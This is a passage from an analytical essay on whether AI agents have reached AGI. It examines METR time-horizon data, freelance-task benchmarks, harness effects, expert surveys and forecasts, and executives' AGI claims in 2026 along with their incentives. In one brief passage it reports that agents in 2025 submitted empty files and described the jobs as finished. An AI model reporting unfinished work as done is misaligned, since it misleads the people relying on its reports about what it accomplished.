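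The long-term trend is clearer than any single figure. The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. At least in software, agents have been able to finish longer and longer tasks, as the agent claim predicts.

### How much of the gain comes from the harness

METR's figures depend little on elaborate harnesses. METR makes most of its measurements with two general-purpose harnesses. The simpler one, ReAct, has the model act, read the result and repeat. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them, then carries out the best action. In February 2026 METR compared both with the harnesses Anthropic and OpenAI designed for programming with their own models.

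Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both companies had designed their harnesses for work alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, though no user was there to reply. Since METR's own harnesses are simple and not tuned to particular models, most of the growth in the time horizon probably comes from the models.

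The evidence from freelance projects is thinner. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two harnesses. It scored 1.7% when it typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen, a difference of only two projects (four versus two).

Anthropic's table does not show how much of the later rise to 41.3% came from the harness. To separate the harness's contribution from the model's, researchers would have to run both an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness. For example, if the new model scored 41% in the new harness and 35% in the old one, the new harness would add 6 points to that model's score. The harness's share also depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness made a large difference because it determined how much the model could remember between moves.

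These comparisons are all between different harnesses. Without a harness, a language model could not open the client's files.

### The work these tests leave out

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs that depend on a client, such as tutoring, and jobs that depend on a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. So they acknowledge that a perfect score would not show that an agent could replace people in all remote work.

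METR's tasks are even tidier. They come with clear instructions and a scoring program, and they require no knowledge of a company's history or existing code. METR compares them to work that a new employee or outside contractor could do in the stated time, since someone who already knows the project would often be faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks and when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

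Running a small shop would combine most of what is missing, though a person would still have to fill the shelves. The agent would have to bargain with suppliers, refuse customers who ask for unreasonable discounts, and notice after a month that a product wasn't selling, with no instructions for what to do next.

The length of a task alone is less of an obstacle. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a huge game to run on another system. These jobs would take people many weeks, but they are all very well specified. An agent writing a compiler can find its mistakes as it goes by checking whether the compiler translates test programs correctly. Mistakes in running a shop also show up in its accounts, but usually only after the shop has lost the money.

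Horizons also differ greatly between fields. In January 2026 a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper wrote in a METR post that horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. He estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Some of these gaps have probably shrunk since then. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, and 64.9% on a set of simulated robot tasks where Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6%. But Anthropic ran the robot test itself, and simulations are more forgiving than the physical world. The evidence is still weakest for physical work. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI, since several definitions cover only non-physical tasks.

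### Whether unreliable work shows a lack of general intelligence

Marcus and Davis objected in 2023 that language models were not competent enough to count as AGI. One could extend their objection to agents, on the grounds that a generally intelligent worker can be trusted with ordinary jobs and these agents fail at most of them. Proponents of the AGI claim answer that people make mistakes too, and that usefulness is different from intelligence.

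They are right that usefulness is different from general intelligence. A clever teenager has general intelligence but would earn almost nothing as an architect, while a calculator is very useful and has no general intelligence. According to the January post, some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. That threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it, not on the agent's intelligence.

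The Remote Labor Index is particularly poor evidence for the critics' inference, because hardly anybody could do all 23 kinds of work to a professional standard, and a single person working alone would fail most of the projects too. Mazeika and colleagues argue in the other direction, more plausibly, that an AI able to automate all current remote work without having been fitted to those jobs would probably have many of the same general cognitive skills as people.

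However, proponents who use OpenAI's definition of AGI can't separate it from usefulness, because that definition is based on economically valuable work. Failing at more than half of a sample of paid projects is therefore direct evidence against having reached AGI by that definition.

The reply that people err too is harder to assess, because neither study measured how often people fail under the same conditions. Most of the professional work in the Remote Labor Index consists of samples that freelancers chose to sell, and they had little reason to offer their failures. METR calculates the length of a task only from successful attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Both studies compare agents with people who succeeded. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail too, so the scores overstate the gap between agents and people by an unknown amount.

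The pattern of an agent's failures is more informative than their rate. An agent with a 50% horizon may solve some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to the forum post, METR's suite contained 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten only some of the time, and five never.

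The ten mixed results give the critics little support. Nobody completes a day's programming by luck, so apart from any undetected cheating, even an occasional success shows that the model has the necessary skills. If an agent succeeds half the time, three independent attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, which helps if someone can recognise a good result. The five tasks it never solved are better evidence of a missing ability, because repetition would not help there, but a few unsolved tasks in one field can't show what is missing.

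Agents also made some mistakes that people rarely make. In 2025, agents sent empty files and described the job as finished, which few human animators would do. Critics could reasonably say that these agents lacked a basic awareness of whether the work was done. The much higher scores of 2026 make it unlikely that this was a fixed limit of agents built on language models. Those scores don't show that GPT-4 itself was early AGI, though, because agents released more than two years after it still failed at 97% of the projects.

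The need for supervision may fall more slowly than agents' horizons grow. According to the January post, doubling an agent's horizon does not double the amount of work it can take over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably have a more complicated problem each time, which will take a person longer to fix.

The same author thinks there is a good argument that a true AGI would have an infinite time horizon. People do fail at long projects, but they can generally keep doing the next day's work however long the project runs, because they keep notes, learn the job and correct earlier mistakes. If that is right, the decline in success on longer tasks is better evidence of what agents still lack than any fixed error rate. If the agent claim is also right, β should fall towards zero as agents improve, so that a task's length matters less and less. METR's figures do not yet show whether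 this is happening, because its suite has too few long tasks to estimate success on them precisely.

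## What experts, forecasters and companies say

Tests can't yet settle whether agents will reach AGI, so people often ask experts. Their opinions are weaker evidence than experiments because they depend on what the experts know about the models, how they define AGI, and sometimes their own stake in the answer. But experts may weigh the evidence better than outsiders do, and company staff have used models that nobody else has tried.

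### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey that critics cite most often. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had recently said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI.

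According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part in the survey. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, but only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, and those with firm views about AGI were probably more likely to answer.

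The question is also narrower than the agent claim. Scaling up usually means using more data, bigger networks and more computation. A respondent could think scaling up is unlikely to produce AGI and still expect AGI from an agent that combines a language model with lasting memory and practice in many environments. The question is closer to the data claim, but respondents had to decide what counted as a current approach. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers was just becoming common, and some may have considered it a new approach rather than a current one.

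Models have improved a great deal since then, but much of the improvement came from new kinds of training. This is roughly what someone who doubted scaling alone would have expected, so the improvement doesn't show that the majority was wrong.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly answers questions about AI's future. It includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with an exceptionally accurate record of forecasting world events. The experts' answers are more than snap judgements, as they took a median of 44 minutes to complete each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

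The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

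The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. News reports often leave out the "if". Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 0.8 gives a rough overall probability:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
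| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

This milestone is very demanding. A system that beat the average professional at everything would not meet it, and neither would one that fell short in a single occupation. Someone could therefore expect it in 2050 and also believe that GPT-4 was an early AGI.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, a prediction that can be checked sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by more than four fifths of the increase expected by the end of the year.

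Experts probably underestimated progress in software, but their 2050 date for agents doing every office job isn't necessarily too late. They expected agents to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, so they evidently think the other office jobs will take about two more decades. Their caution fits METR's finding that the tasks agents can complete are much shorter in some fields than in software.

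Later surveys have asked about other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's tenth survey, which was about AI's possible benefits. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. People with almost any view about AGI could want that, since a system could be dangerous without being general.

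### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

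Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had defined AGI or given a test or threshold for it.

Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, but that time he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether an AI could start a technology business and build it into a $1 billion company. Fortune (2026) calls this a very unusual test. TechSpot reports that Huang thought an AI could run a company of that value, though not Nvidia. On a later earnings call, he described the AGI milestone as senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI that covers only some tasks is close to a contradiction, because people usually call such a system narrow AI.

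Most of the outside researchers who responded were sceptical, but for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Even if this prediction proves correct, it would refute the declarations only if AGI has to match every human cognitive ability.

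Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, and she pointed out that wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward affect which work is valuable. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence. But her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can tell, since without a stable definition it is as hard to show that Astra is not AGI as to show that it is.

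For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three people who have worked on the idea of AGI for years. Agüera y Arcas repeated his view that AGI came with the first large language models. He now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because predicting words requires so much knowledge of the world. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, who can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs don't separate language and reasoning as cleanly.

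Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and learn better from far less reading. Like Chollet, he judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark. His first point is a strange objection to a claim about human-level intelligence, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be an AGI by most definitions.

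Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester quotes this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but also criticises Marcus for switching from a definition he helped write, which scores models out of 100, to a list of ten tasks from a bet. Forrester considers some of those tasks closer to superintelligence. Forrester's criticism is fair if Marcus treats the ten tasks as the minimum for AGI. But as the AGI Society describes the list, completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, and a system could complete fewer and still be general.

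### What each side has to gain

Huang's company sells the chips that developers use to train and run these models. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more chips in the same post, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Fortune observed in 2025 that AGI predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy.

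OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI changed when its contract with Microsoft changed. Under the old agreement, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to first use of OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI could gain independence by declaring AGI, and Microsoft had good reason to dispute the claim.

The AGI clause was gone by September 2026. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can now use without consequence. Altman himself had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Without the clause, OpenAI has one less reason to declare AGI too early, but it also no longer has to convince anyone else that it has reached AGI.

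Brockman has a strategic interest as well. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, published before Astra's release, he said the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just given up video generation to concentrate on those models. He may have made that choice because he believed the claim, but it also gave him a reason to keep defending it.

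Critics seldom have as much money at stake, but they may have built careers on other approaches. Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Some of them presumably work on such techniques, which would matter less if scaling were enough. Only 23.7% said that reasoning requires a formal system and solver, and the report responded by suggesting more effort to communicate the importance and success of formal methods. The report also notes that the leading models are too expensive for universities to develop, so most respondents could not have built one.

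LeCun had interests on both sides, since he had proposed a rival to LLMs but worked for a company that develops them. Such interests are a reason to give little weight to an unsupported claim, such as Huang's, but they don't make either side wrong, and an argument with evidence should still be judged on its merits.

### What a survey can measure

A survey on whether AGI has arrived measures how people define AGI at least as much as what they believe about AI. Suppose that 100 researchers agree completely about what Astra can and can't do, but 60 of them think AGI needs lasting memory, which Astra lacks, and the other 40 don't. A survey will find that 40% consider Astra AGI. If ten of the 60 then drop the memory requirement, the figure will rise to 50%, even though Astra hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new about it.

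Giving everyone the same definition helps, but small differences in wording can still change forecasts a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for automating every occupation it was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, and the 69-year gap can't reflect a consistent view.

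The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) gives a more extreme example. People who estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of 1 in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

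The post also criticises the panel for asking its members to predict what the panel will come to believe. This avoids the need for an outside judge, but it combines a forecast of when a system will meet the definition with a forecast of when the panel will agree that it has. A member who expects such a system in 2040 might still answer 2050, because they think other members will take ten years to admit it.

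Surveys show changes in opinion better when the same people answer the same question twice. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On average, both groups came to expect more from AI, and this result does not depend on how each member defined AGI.

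Questions about specific events also let researchers check who was right. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Claude and Alpöge have since solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. People can argue about whether a proof with that much human guidance counts, but they can settle that by agreeing how much help to allow. One result can't prove that 30% was unreasonable, though it does favour the experts who expected faster progress in mathematics.
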